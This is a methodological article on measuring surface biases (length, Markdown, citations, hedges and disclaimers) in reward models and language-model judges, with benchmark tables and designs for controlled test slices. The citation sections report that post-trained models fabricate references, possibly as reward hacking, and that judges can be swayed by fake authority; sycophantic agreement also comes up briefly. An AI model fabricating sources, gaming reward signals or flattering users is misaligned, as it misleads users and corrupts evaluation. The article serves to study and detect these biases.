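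They also tried weights based on length alone. Let $z$ be the chosen answer's word count minus the rejected one's, measured in standard deviations from the average difference. With the values they report, the weight is about $0.97 - 2.47z$ for pairs with $z$ between −1 and 1, and 1 for all others. The table shows results from one training run of each kind, with three published models for comparison.

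| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Rubric effect | Surface effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 0.48 | +0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 0.38 | +0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, length-only weights | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 0.24 | −0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.57 | +0.66 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
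| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.75 | +0.23 |

The length-only version beats patterning by 18 points on Hard accuracy. But it now does better when the correct answer is plain than when it is elaborate, so one bias has replaced another. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell from 74.0% to 64.6%, while patterning's fell by only 1.5 points.

The formula suggests why the length correction overshot. The weight turns negative once $z$ passes about 0.4, so for many pairs whose chosen answer was only moderately longer, the model was presumably trained to prefer the answer people had rejected. Wang and colleagues didn't tune this version, and a gentler correction might do much better. The result still shows that Hard accuracy can rise by 30 points while the reward model gets worse.

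The last two columns are a rough way to estimate the rubric and surface effects from accuracies when the individual scores aren't available. If the margins are normally distributed with the same spread in aligned and opposed pairs, then

$$\frac{Q}{\text{SD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big], \qquad \frac{S}{\text{SD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})\big]$$

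where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). Normal accuracy offers a check, because it should equal $\Phi(Q/\text{SD})$. The prediction is 1 to 4 points too low for five of the models and 7 points too low for the length-only version, probably because the calculation pools domains that behave very differently.

Even so, the conversion shows that a small gap between Easy and Hard doesn't necessarily mean a small surface effect. The newest Skywork model has a gap of only 4 points, against 20 for the patterning model, yet their surface effects are similar (0.23 and 0.27). The Skywork model's gap is smaller mostly because its rubric effect is much larger, which leaves few pairs close enough for form to change which response scores higher. On pairs with subtler errors than RM-BENCH's, the same surface effect might lower its accuracy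 more.

### When length belongs to the answer

Wang and colleagues repeated the ordinary and patterning runs with five random seeds. The average results differ sharply between domains:

| Domain | Easy, before → after patterning | Hard, before → after patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety: harmful prompts | 99.1 → 92.8 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
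| Safety: harmless prompts that sound alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

In chat, the preference for elaborate answers almost disappeared, with 65.5% on Easy pairs and 65.9% on Hard pairs, but in code nothing changed. The short and long code answers are relatively close in length, so the 44-point gap in code may come from something else, such as comments and explanations around the code.

The collapse on harmless prompts is the most instructive result. For the prompt "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?", the better response explains how, while the worse one is a refusal. Answers are usually longer than refusals, so a reward model that has learned to discount length loses a useful signal for telling them apart.

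Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the loss on Easy pairs from 44 points to 13, and Hard accuracy across the benchmark still rose by 14.6 points. An evaluator who finds a length bias should therefore check for prompts like these before correcting it.

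The improvement also needs confirming on other data. Wang and colleagues took the target for the weights from RM-BENCH and tested the result on the same benchmark, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target. Developers who have used a slice to adjust a reward model need a new slice to evaluate it.

### Summaries change content as well as length

RM-BENCH's main weakness is the way Liu and colleagues made the shorter forms. The average token counts for the better answers show how much each form leaves out:

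| Domain | Short | Long, plain | Long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

Cutting a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 drops information unless the original was nearly all padding. For the long plain form, GPT-4o was instructed to remove the Markdown without altering the content, but in the safety domain that form has less than half the tokens of the Markdown one. Removing Markdown symbols alone can't explain a drop that large.

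The benchmark's own answers about Schrödinger's cat show what went missing. The Markdown version of the correct answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer. The long plain version mentions none of them. Under the invented rubric from earlier, with 3 points for superposition, 1 for the box and its atom and 1 for the cat being both alive and dead, the six answers earn these points:

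| | Short | Long, plain | Long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better (superposition) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Worse (entanglement) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The better answer leads by 3 points when both answers have the same form. It leads by 4 points when the better answer is in Markdown and the worse one is short, and by 2 when those forms are swapped. A score that followed this rubric perfectly would still rank every pair correctly, but its margins would be smaller on Hard pairs. With ordinary errors added, it would be less accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, even if it had no bias towards form.

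Some of the surface effect in RM-BENCH is therefore credit for content. How much depends on the rubric. If the only criterion is factual accuracy, the missing Geiger counter doesn't matter and the whole gap counts as a surface effect. More of the gap would count as credit for content under a rubric that rewards coverage.

The same-surface pairs aren't perfectly matched in length either. In chat, the worse answers average 406 tokens in the plain form and 489 in Markdown, about 16% longer than the better ones. This puts a reward model that scores longer answers higher at a slight disadvantage even on Normal pairs, so its Normal accuracy in chat may understate how well it detects errors.

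Padding a short answer, as in the earlier examples, avoids the main problem. The code results suggest also checking whether reward models prefer very plain answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that one reward model, tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm, strongly preferred code with no explanation, a bias their benchmark wasn't designed to measure.

### Telling padding from completeness

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested padding and completeness separately. Five general-purpose language models compared two answers at a time and chose one or declared a tie, so the results may not carry over to trained reward models.

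In the first test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so the judge should prefer neither version. Expansion bias is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. In the second test, a program cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence. The longer answer is better in these pairs, and truncation accuracy is the share in which the judge picks it.

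| Judge | Expansion bias | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Soumik divides the judges into three that favour length and two that are more sensitive to quality, but the sample is too small to establish this division. With 50 pairs and few ties, the 95% interval around each expansion bias is roughly ±0.25 to ±0.28. Only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer the longer answer, and Claude's apparent preference for brevity could easily be chance.

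In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and treated whichever answer was longer as the long one. This gets the direction of the length difference right, but any padding in these pairs is in the shorter answer.

High truncation accuracy doesn't rule out a length bias, as Soumik acknowledges, because a judge that only counted words would also score 1.00. What it does rule out is a judge that ignores both length and completeness, or one that always prefers brevity. A third comparison would fill the gap. The evaluator pads the truncated answer with sentences that earn no points until it is as long as the full one, then compares the two:

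| Comparison | Score follows a rubric that rewards coverage | Score rewards length only | Score penalises length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer against the original | About equal | Padded wins | Original wins |
| Full answer against the truncated one | Full wins | Full wins | Truncated wins |
| Full answer against the truncated one, padded to the same length | Full wins | About equal | About equal |

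Each kind of scorer now produces a different pattern across the three rows. The last row is an ordinary same-surface pair, so it also directly measures how sensitive the scorer is to missing content. An evaluator who has already built four answers per prompt can get all three comparisons if padding is the surface property and a missing criterion is the difference in quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested length, using RATE's double rewriting and 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. The models they tested chose the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time, a fairly mild preference. Their example of a verbose rewrite shows how easily lengthening an answer can add facts. The original says that regular exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The rewrite adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a fall in cortisol, all of which a rubric might reasonably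 reward.

### Markdown with the content unchanged

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a writer can turn a sentence into a numbered list and keep nearly every word. Soumik's judges compared 50 plain answers with Markdown versions meant to have the same content, once in each order so that a preference for the first answer would cancel out. The bias towards Markdown, on the same scale from −1 to +1, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. This was larger than the expansion bias for every judge except Llama, for which the two were about equal.

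Perhaps Markdown simply makes answers easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. They picked Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o picked it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. The comparison is suggestive, but two readers are very few, one of them designed the study, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. (A third volunteer chose the first response every time. Soumik could spot this and discard the answers because the order was random.)

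The bias also varied with the subject:

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.90 | −0.15 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.45 |

Each figure comes from ten answers shown in both orders, so small differences mean little. The broad pattern makes sense, since headings and lists suit a worked solution better than a story. A formatting slice of technical questions would therefore give a very different result from a slice of fiction, so an evaluator should report the topics separately.

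The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred lists even more strongly, choosing the list version 89.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so if the 89.5% figure describes those models, people must have chosen the list roughly three-quarters of the time or more. Soumik's two readers chose Markdown far less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the majority of three votes, which exaggerates a mild preference and may explain part of the difference. If each person independently picked the list 67% of the time, the majority would pick it about 75% of the time.

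A reward score can agree with human preferences without following the rubric. If people like lists but the rubric doesn't mention them, scoring a response higher for using lists is still a surface effect.

Formatting and length are easy to confuse here as well. Wang and colleagues checked which features of a training pair correlated with its weight under patterning. Numbered lists, bullet points and headers in the chosen answer were weakly associated with lower weights, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.08. Among pairs whose two answers were within 30 words of each other in length, those correlations shrank to between −0.02 and +0.01. Patterning had apparently corrected for length but hardly for formatting, although RM-BENCH varies both.

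Formatting may still have an effect of its own. Wang and colleagues compare their method with SteerRM, which finds features inside a reward model that respond to Markdown and suppresses them when the model scores an answer. In its main set-up, SteerRM raised one model's Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered its Easy accuracy by 5.5. Length and Markdown probably both contribute to RM-BENCH's gap, so correcting only one would probably leave some of it.

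Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that a reward model can develop a significant preference for a format when less than 1% of its training data is biased. This sensitivity to training data may also make the bias fairly easy to reduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that labelled the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse. Across their five features, the average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench. The models' disagreement with people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

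## Citation-like strings

A citation is harder to hold fixed than bold text, which a writer can remove without changing what an answer claims. A citation is itself a claim that a particular source exists and supports the sentence. It is evidence only if that claim is true, but a false citation can look exactly the same.

An evaluator needs four versions of the same claim: one with no citation, one with a real source that supports it, one with a real source that doesn't, and one with an invented source. A fifth version, with a bracketed number but no matching reference, shows how much the appearance of a citation alone affects the reward score.

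### Which score differences the rubric allows

Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question gives 2 points for saying that ibuprofen might affect how lisinopril works. A stricter rubric adds 1 point for naming a real source that supports this. Each answer below starts with "Ibuprofen might affect how lisinopril works."

| Condition | What follows the claim | Points, claim only | Points, claim and source |
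|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | Lisinopril is a tablet that many people take once a day for blood pressure. | 2 | 2 |
| Marker only | [1] Lisinopril is a pill that many people take each day for blood pressure. | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, supports the claim | Source: NHS, Taking lisinopril with other medicines and herbal supplements. | 2 | 3 |
| Real source, doesn't support it | Source: NHS, Taking amlodipine with other medicines and herbal supplements. | 2 | 2 |
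| Invented source | Source: NHS, Taking lisinopril alongside other medicines and home remedies. | 2 | 2 |

Amlodipine is a different blood pressure medicine, so a page about it doesn't support a claim about lisinopril. All five answers should score about the same under the first rubric, while only the supporting source should raise the score under the second.

Many rubrics also have a general criterion such as "contains no false statements". An answer that cites an invented source arguably fails it, so a lower score would follow the rubric even if no criterion mentions citations.

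A reward model may be unable to tell these sources apart, because it usually receives only the prompt and the answer, and the invented title is as plausible as the real one. If it raises the score by the same amount for both, it fails the second rubric, but perhaps only because it can't look up the sources. The evaluator can test this by putting the text of the real pages in the prompt. If the model still scores all the cited answers alike, it isn't using that text.

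The citation part of the training reward in *DR Tulu* scores separately whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. One component is the share of cited reference numbers that match a document the system retrieved. For another, a language model rates whether the cited text supports each claim fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it does. A citation to a retrieved but irrelevant document therefore passes the first check and fails the second.

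### Building the slice

1. **Write a correct and an incorrect claim of equal length.** Here the evaluator can replace "might" with "won't", which also has five characters.

2. **Attach all five endings to both claims.** This gives ten answers per prompt.

3. **Match the length with neutral filler.** Each ending in the table adds 75 characters to the claim.

4. **Keep the author, venue, year and position constant.** All three sources above name the NHS, and all three come after the claim. If the real source were the NHS and the invented one a blog, the comparison would also test the publisher's reputation.

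5. **Check every source by hand.** Someone has to open the real pages to see what they support, and search for the invented title to make sure that it doesn't exist.

Changing the claim also changes whether the real source supports it. The NHS page on lisinopril supports the correct claim but contradicts the incorrect one, so under the stricter rubric it earns a point only in the answer with the correct claim. Scores that follow that rubric should therefore show an interaction between claim and citation. To support the incorrect claim with a real source, the evaluator would need one that is wrong, such as an outdated guideline.

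The marker-only score minus the no-citation score measures the effect of a citation's appearance. The invented-source score minus the marker-only score measures the effect of adding a name and title for a source that doesn't exist. If the ending with a supporting source scores higher than the one with an invented source, that suggests the score responds to evidence.

People may respond to the markers themselves. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that literature reviews with more citations consistently received higher preference scores, and suggests that the many visible author-and-year markers made them look more credible. Those reviews probably also covered more papers, so the marker-only version is worth including.

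Checking the sources is difficult. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve language models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, and extracted 40,840 citations from the answers. Automatic database checks agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, so a language model with web search reviewed the citations that the databases couldn't confirm. Naboulsi also planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the pipeline labelled none that way, probably because it mostly checked whether works exist. Such a pipeline is therefore not a reliable way to fill the fourth row of the table.

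Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. It seems best to leave both kinds of borderline citation out of a slice, since neither fits cleanly into one condition.

The policy can invent realistic citations. Naboulsi estimates that models with post-training (the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant) fabricated a citation in 34% of answers to a neutral prompt and 74% when the prompt asked for citations. The figure was 45% when the prompt asked for a comparably long answer without mentioning sources. The 28-point gap between the citation and length prompts shrinks to 13 points under the originally planned labelling, but under both labellings, asking for citations increased fabrication beyond the effect of length.

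### Do judges reward fake references?

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that language models acting as judges favour answers with fake references. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into an automatic test with 150 pairs of answers. A language model adds a reference to an invented book to the worse answer, and the test records whether the judge's choice stays the same. In the paper's example, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 comes with a page reference to a book on decimal comparison.

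This can catch a judge that rewards citations, but a judge that penalises them will usually pass, because it already preferred the other answer and the fake book only strengthens that preference.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to raise a model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, by adding references to its answers. In one version, they appended real references on the general subject, such as cybersecurity, though these often had little to do with the answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text. The score fell by 49% in the first version and 48% in the second, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

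Adding unneeded references halved the score, so the judge was not invariant to them. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges are robust to this trick, which is right only in the sense that it didn't raise the score. In a separate test on another model's answers, changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%. The same judge may therefore have penalised unneeded references far more than factual errors, although the two tests used different answers.

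Some of the penalty may be legitimate. Concision is a criterion in both the benchmark's standard judging instructions and Feuer and colleagues' modified version, and a list of loosely related references makes an answer longer without making it more useful. Feuer and colleagues didn't test neutral filler of the same length, so it's unclear how much of the loss was due to the citations.

### When only wrong answers have citations

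*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct added fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon, such as "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT", to the incorrect answers, while the correct answers stayed plain. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer.

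| Judge | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning about authority bias | Judge reviews its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The gains are large, and the warning takes almost no effort to add. But every pair is opposed, so a warning that made judges distrust all citations would also appear to work.

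Yin and colleagues note that when Claude reviewed its first verdicts, it didn't turn correct ones into incorrect ones. That can't rule out over-correction on this test, because the plain answer is always right and extra suspicion of citations can only help. Two quite different explanations fit Claude's results:

| Explanation | Prompt | Only the wrong answer has citations | Neither has citations | Only the correct answer has citations |
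|---|---|---|---|---|
| The warning removes a preference for citations | Standard | 79% | 91% | 97% |
| | Warning | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| The warning reverses it | Standard | 79% | 85% | 90% |
| | Warning | 91% | 85% | 77% |

Only the 79% and 91% in the first results column come from the experiment, and both are rounded. The other figures are invented, and the evaluator would have to measure the real values to know which explanation is right.

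The missing middle column also makes the standard-prompt results hard to interpret. Claude's 21% error rate includes both mistakes caused by the citations and mistakes it would have made anyway. Gemma's 51% could mean that citations influenced it about as strongly as correctness did, or that it was close to guessing. The added material presumably also made the wrong answers longer.

Yin and Feuer seem to have found opposite effects, but they tested different kinds of citations. Feuer and colleagues added references to finished answers, mostly without changing the argument. In Yin and colleagues' test, the fake study is part of the argument for a false claim. I suspect this explains much of the difference in results, though the judges and questions also differ. A slice should include both kinds, with separate results for each.

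### Citations in human preferences

If people prefer answers with irrelevant citations, a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' votes on answers from models with web search. In a model of those votes, the coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

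*SciArena* (2025), a platform like Search Arena where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, found that its users preferred correctly attributed citations and were influenced much less by citation count than Search Arena's users. A reward model's bias may therefore depend on whose votes it was trained on.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, controlling for each answer's length and amount of unique content. It also separated the number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer spreads its citations over many sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity, relative to the other answer, raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

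With diversity held constant, many of the extra citations must repeat sources the answer already cites, so this finding doesn't quite mean that researchers want fewer sources. In a second, much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, people also penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, so a citation marker with no matching reference may count against an answer when someone checks.

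### What AuthorityBench measures

The largest crossed experiment on citations measures a different outcome. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench by pairing each of 110,282 true or false claims with a real citation and with a fabricated one, which gives 220,564 prompts. Every claim also appears without a citation. They tested seven models, four of them on a subset of 15,000 prompts.

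AuthorityBench measures hallucination, not reward scores. It puts a cited claim in the prompt, and a second language model judges whether the tested model's response is factually wrong. A model could respond incorrectly to a cited claim and still score cited answers fairly, or the reverse.

The results support including true claims in the design, because an experiment limited to false ones would have missed an increase in GPT 5.4 mini's hallucination rate. On true claims, that rate was 17.6% without a citation and 37.3% with a fabricated one. A real citation also raised it by 15.6 points, so most of the increase didn't depend on the source being fake. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6.5 points but raised it for some other models.

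In Khurana and colleagues' results, Gemma 3 4B hallucinated on 42.2% of false claims with no citation and 24.1% of true claims with fabricated citations. This contradicts their description of true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model.

"Real" in AuthorityBench also means only that the publication exists. Half of the citations come from a different field than the claim, and the real citations for general-knowledge claims come from science, medicine and law. Unlike the five endings above, the benchmark therefore doesn't separate sources that support the claim from sources that don't.

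Its controls help evaluators decide what to hold constant. Venue prestige changed hallucination rates by at most 3.7 points within any model, in no consistent direction, and author surnames made little difference in the models tested on the full dataset. The wording and position of the citation mattered more, with gaps of 4 to 17 points between formats. Opening with "According to" and the source was usually the riskiest. Reward models may respond differently, so evaluators should still hold venue and author fixed, but those with limited time should probably vary position first.

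### Few tests on reward models

Few published studies test how citations affect reward models that output a score. None of the experiments above tests such a model under all four citation conditions while controlling for correctness and length.

The closest evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who tested Skywork-Critic-70B, a generative reward model that writes its choice between two answers instead of scoring each one. On the SciArena comparisons, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 7.0. Both effects were in the same direction as in the researchers' preferences but several times larger. The other three judges, which weren't trained as reward models, showed weaker or no significant effects of citation count.

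Adding a citation to a new source increases both count and diversity, so these figures don't show whether doing so would help or hurt. The judging prompt asked for "appropriate use of citations", so citations were part of the standard, but the judges had no access to the sources. A crossed slice could show whether Skywork-Critic was penalising repetition, which the prompt might justify, or citations in general.

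Naboulsi simulated a more naive evaluator by training a simple preference model on four surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources exist. It ranked a post-trained model's answer above the corresponding base model's in 86% of pairs, and in 79% of pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one. Naboulsi points out that this control is weak because it still allows comparisons between one citation and none. The experiment shows that a reward based on how citations look would favour post-trained answers, but it can't show that any reward model in use has learned such a reward.

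## Disclaimers, expressed confidence and tone

"I am not a doctor", "probably" and "ask a pharmacist" all make an answer sound cautious, so it is tempting to treat them as one surface property. But "I am not a doctor" leaves every claim about ibuprofen unchanged, "probably" weakens a claim, and "ask a pharmacist" tells the reader to do something. Before testing any of these markers, an evaluator has to sort them by what they do to the answer:

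| Marker | Example | Does it change what the answer asserts? |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I am not a doctor; this is only general information." | Not about ibuprofen |
| Hedge on one claim | "Paracetamol is possibly safer." | Yes, it weakens the claim |
| Uncertainty that matches the evidence | "Ibuprofen may affect how lisinopril works." | Yes, and without "may" the claim would be too strong |
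| Referral to an expert | "Ask a pharmacist before you take any ibuprofen." | Yes, it adds an instruction |
| Politeness | "Thank you for asking." | No |
| Enthusiasm | "Paracetamol is generally safer!" | Usually not |
| Agreement with the user | "Yes, daily ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril." | Yes, it endorses what the user believes |

A needless hedge and a justified one can use the same word. An editor who deletes "may" from the claim about lisinopril to make it sound confident introduces an error.

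Agreement is easy to mistake for tone because it often comes with warmth and flattery. But unlike "you're right to ask", which is a courtesy, "you're right" endorses a claim. If the claim is false, so is the answer, and scoring that answer higher is an error about content that doesn't belong in a tone slice.

### What caution is worth under different rubrics

Rubrics differ on disclaimers more than on most surface properties. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models support people in crisis, scores disclaimers as one of seven dimensions. The median model of 25 met only 8.3% of the disclaimer criteria. For harmless requests, a grader prompt in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead penalizes disclaimers, giving 0, the best score, to a full answer with no caveats and 2 to an answer with a brief disclaimer. It also checks separately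 whether the answer sends the user to a professional without answering the question.

Some rewards penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, allows more hedges in longer captions and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge over the limit, so five excess hedges remove about 39% of the reward.

Other rewards treat uncertainty as part of a correct answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p - \lambda(1-p)$ if it answers, so it does better to abstain whenever

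$$p < \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 50% when $\lambda = 1$ and 99% when $\lambda = 100$, the value suggested for medical diagnosis. A reward model that scored a confident wrong answer above "I don't know" would fail this rubric, even if it ranked complete answers well.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $c$ (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The simplest combination is

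$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A wrong answer then scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.09 at 30%. A model could learn to avoid any calibration loss by giving wrong answers with zero confidence, but this formula scores those answers at exactly 0. A model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is never below 0.

### A slice for each marker

Each slice needs the marker in both correct and incorrect answers, and a neutral filler of the same length in place of the marker. What the scores should do depends on the marker:

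| Marker | Versions to compare | Scores that follow the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Disclaimer; neutral sentence of equal length; neither | Stay the same, unless the rubric requires or forbids disclaimers |
| Hedge on one claim | "Perhaps", "clearly" or neither, in true and false claims | Stay the same if only correctness counts; if calibration counts, fall for true claims and rise for false ones |
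| Uncertainty that matches the evidence | "May" in settled and unsettled claims | Rise for unsettled claims, fall for settled ones |
| Referral | Answer with referral; answer with filler; referral alone | Change by the points the rubric gives for the referral and for the answer |
| Politeness or enthusiasm | Warm wording; neutral wording of equal length | Stay the same |
| Agreement | True and false user beliefs; answers that agree and disagree | Favour the correct answer whatever the user believes |

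The examples that test hedging are easy to match for length because "perhaps" and "clearly" both have seven letters. The claims in them should have a known answer, as a sum does. In the ibuprofen answer, "clearly safer" would overstate the advice that paracetamol is generally safer, so the edit would change accuracy as well as confidence.

The evaluator can also vary a disclaimer's position, placing it at the start of the answer, beside the riskiest claim or at the end. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes how a typical reward model computes its score from its internal state at the last token. That state depends on the whole text, but a closing disclaimer might still affect it differently from an opening one. To vary the number of disclaimers without changing length, the evaluator writes three neutral sentences and replaces none, one or all of them with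 disclaimers.

A test slice for hedging should use several wordings. According to *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), language models don't rank their own expressions of confidence consistently from one dataset to another, so a result for "I think" may not hold for "probably".

To measure the effect of agreeing with the user, the evaluator has to vary the prompt as well as the answer. Half of the prompts state a true belief and half a false one, and each has a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer agrees with the user when the belief is true and disagrees when it is false, so the two halves work like aligned and opposed pairs. The effect of agreement is half the difference between their average margins. The evaluator can test politeness separately by adding "I can see why you'd think so" to answers that correct the user.

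### How judges treat hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, apparently the first controlled test of how confident, neutral and uncertain wording affects language models that judge answers. GPT-4o added common phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" to existing answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural.

In the first part, a judge receives a question, a reference answer and one answer to mark as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges marked answers written by GPT-4 as correct. For incorrect answers, I converted the published accuracies into the share of answers that each judge wrongly accepted.

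| Judge | Correct, confident | Correct, neutral | Correct, hedged | Incorrect, neutral | Incorrect, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

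Hedging raises Llama-3-8B's rejection rate by 40 points for incorrect answers and 47 points for correct ones. Its ability to tell the two apart hardly changes, but a test with only incorrect answers would make hedging seem to improve its judgment.

EMBER has no neutral filler, so hedged answers are longer than neutral ones. Confident markers also add words, but GPT-4o loses only 1.5 points on correct answers when they are added, compared with 19 for hedges, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the larger drop. The choice of hedges may matter more. One example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might reasonably read as declining to answer. Some of the confident wording is also odd, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", so part of the small penalty for confidence may be due to clumsy writing.

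The second part crosses all three wordings for a correct and an incorrect answer to the same instruction, which gives nine versions of each of its 823 pairs. Four of the nine are enough to compare the effect of a hedge with the effect of being correct, using the same conversion from accuracies as for RM-BENCH:

| Judge | Both neutral | Only the incorrect answer hedged | Only the correct answer hedged | Both hedged | Hedge effect ÷ correctness effect |
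|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 78.9% | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 90.4% | 58.0% | 81.0% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 95.5% | 72.0% | 87.2% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 94.9% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 93.1% | 0.2 |

For Llama-3-8B, a hedge had a slightly larger effect than being wrong. The conversion also predicts every judge's accuracy on the neutral pairs to within 2 points, so the effects of hedges and correctness seem roughly additive here. When both answers had a hedge, accuracy stayed within 4 points of that on neutral pairs, as expected when both answers have the same surface features.

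GPT-4o was largely unaffected by hedges when it compared pairs of answers, but not when it scored answers one at a time, so a judge that passes in one format also needs to be tested in the other.

The penalty can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, the figure fell to 22.8%.

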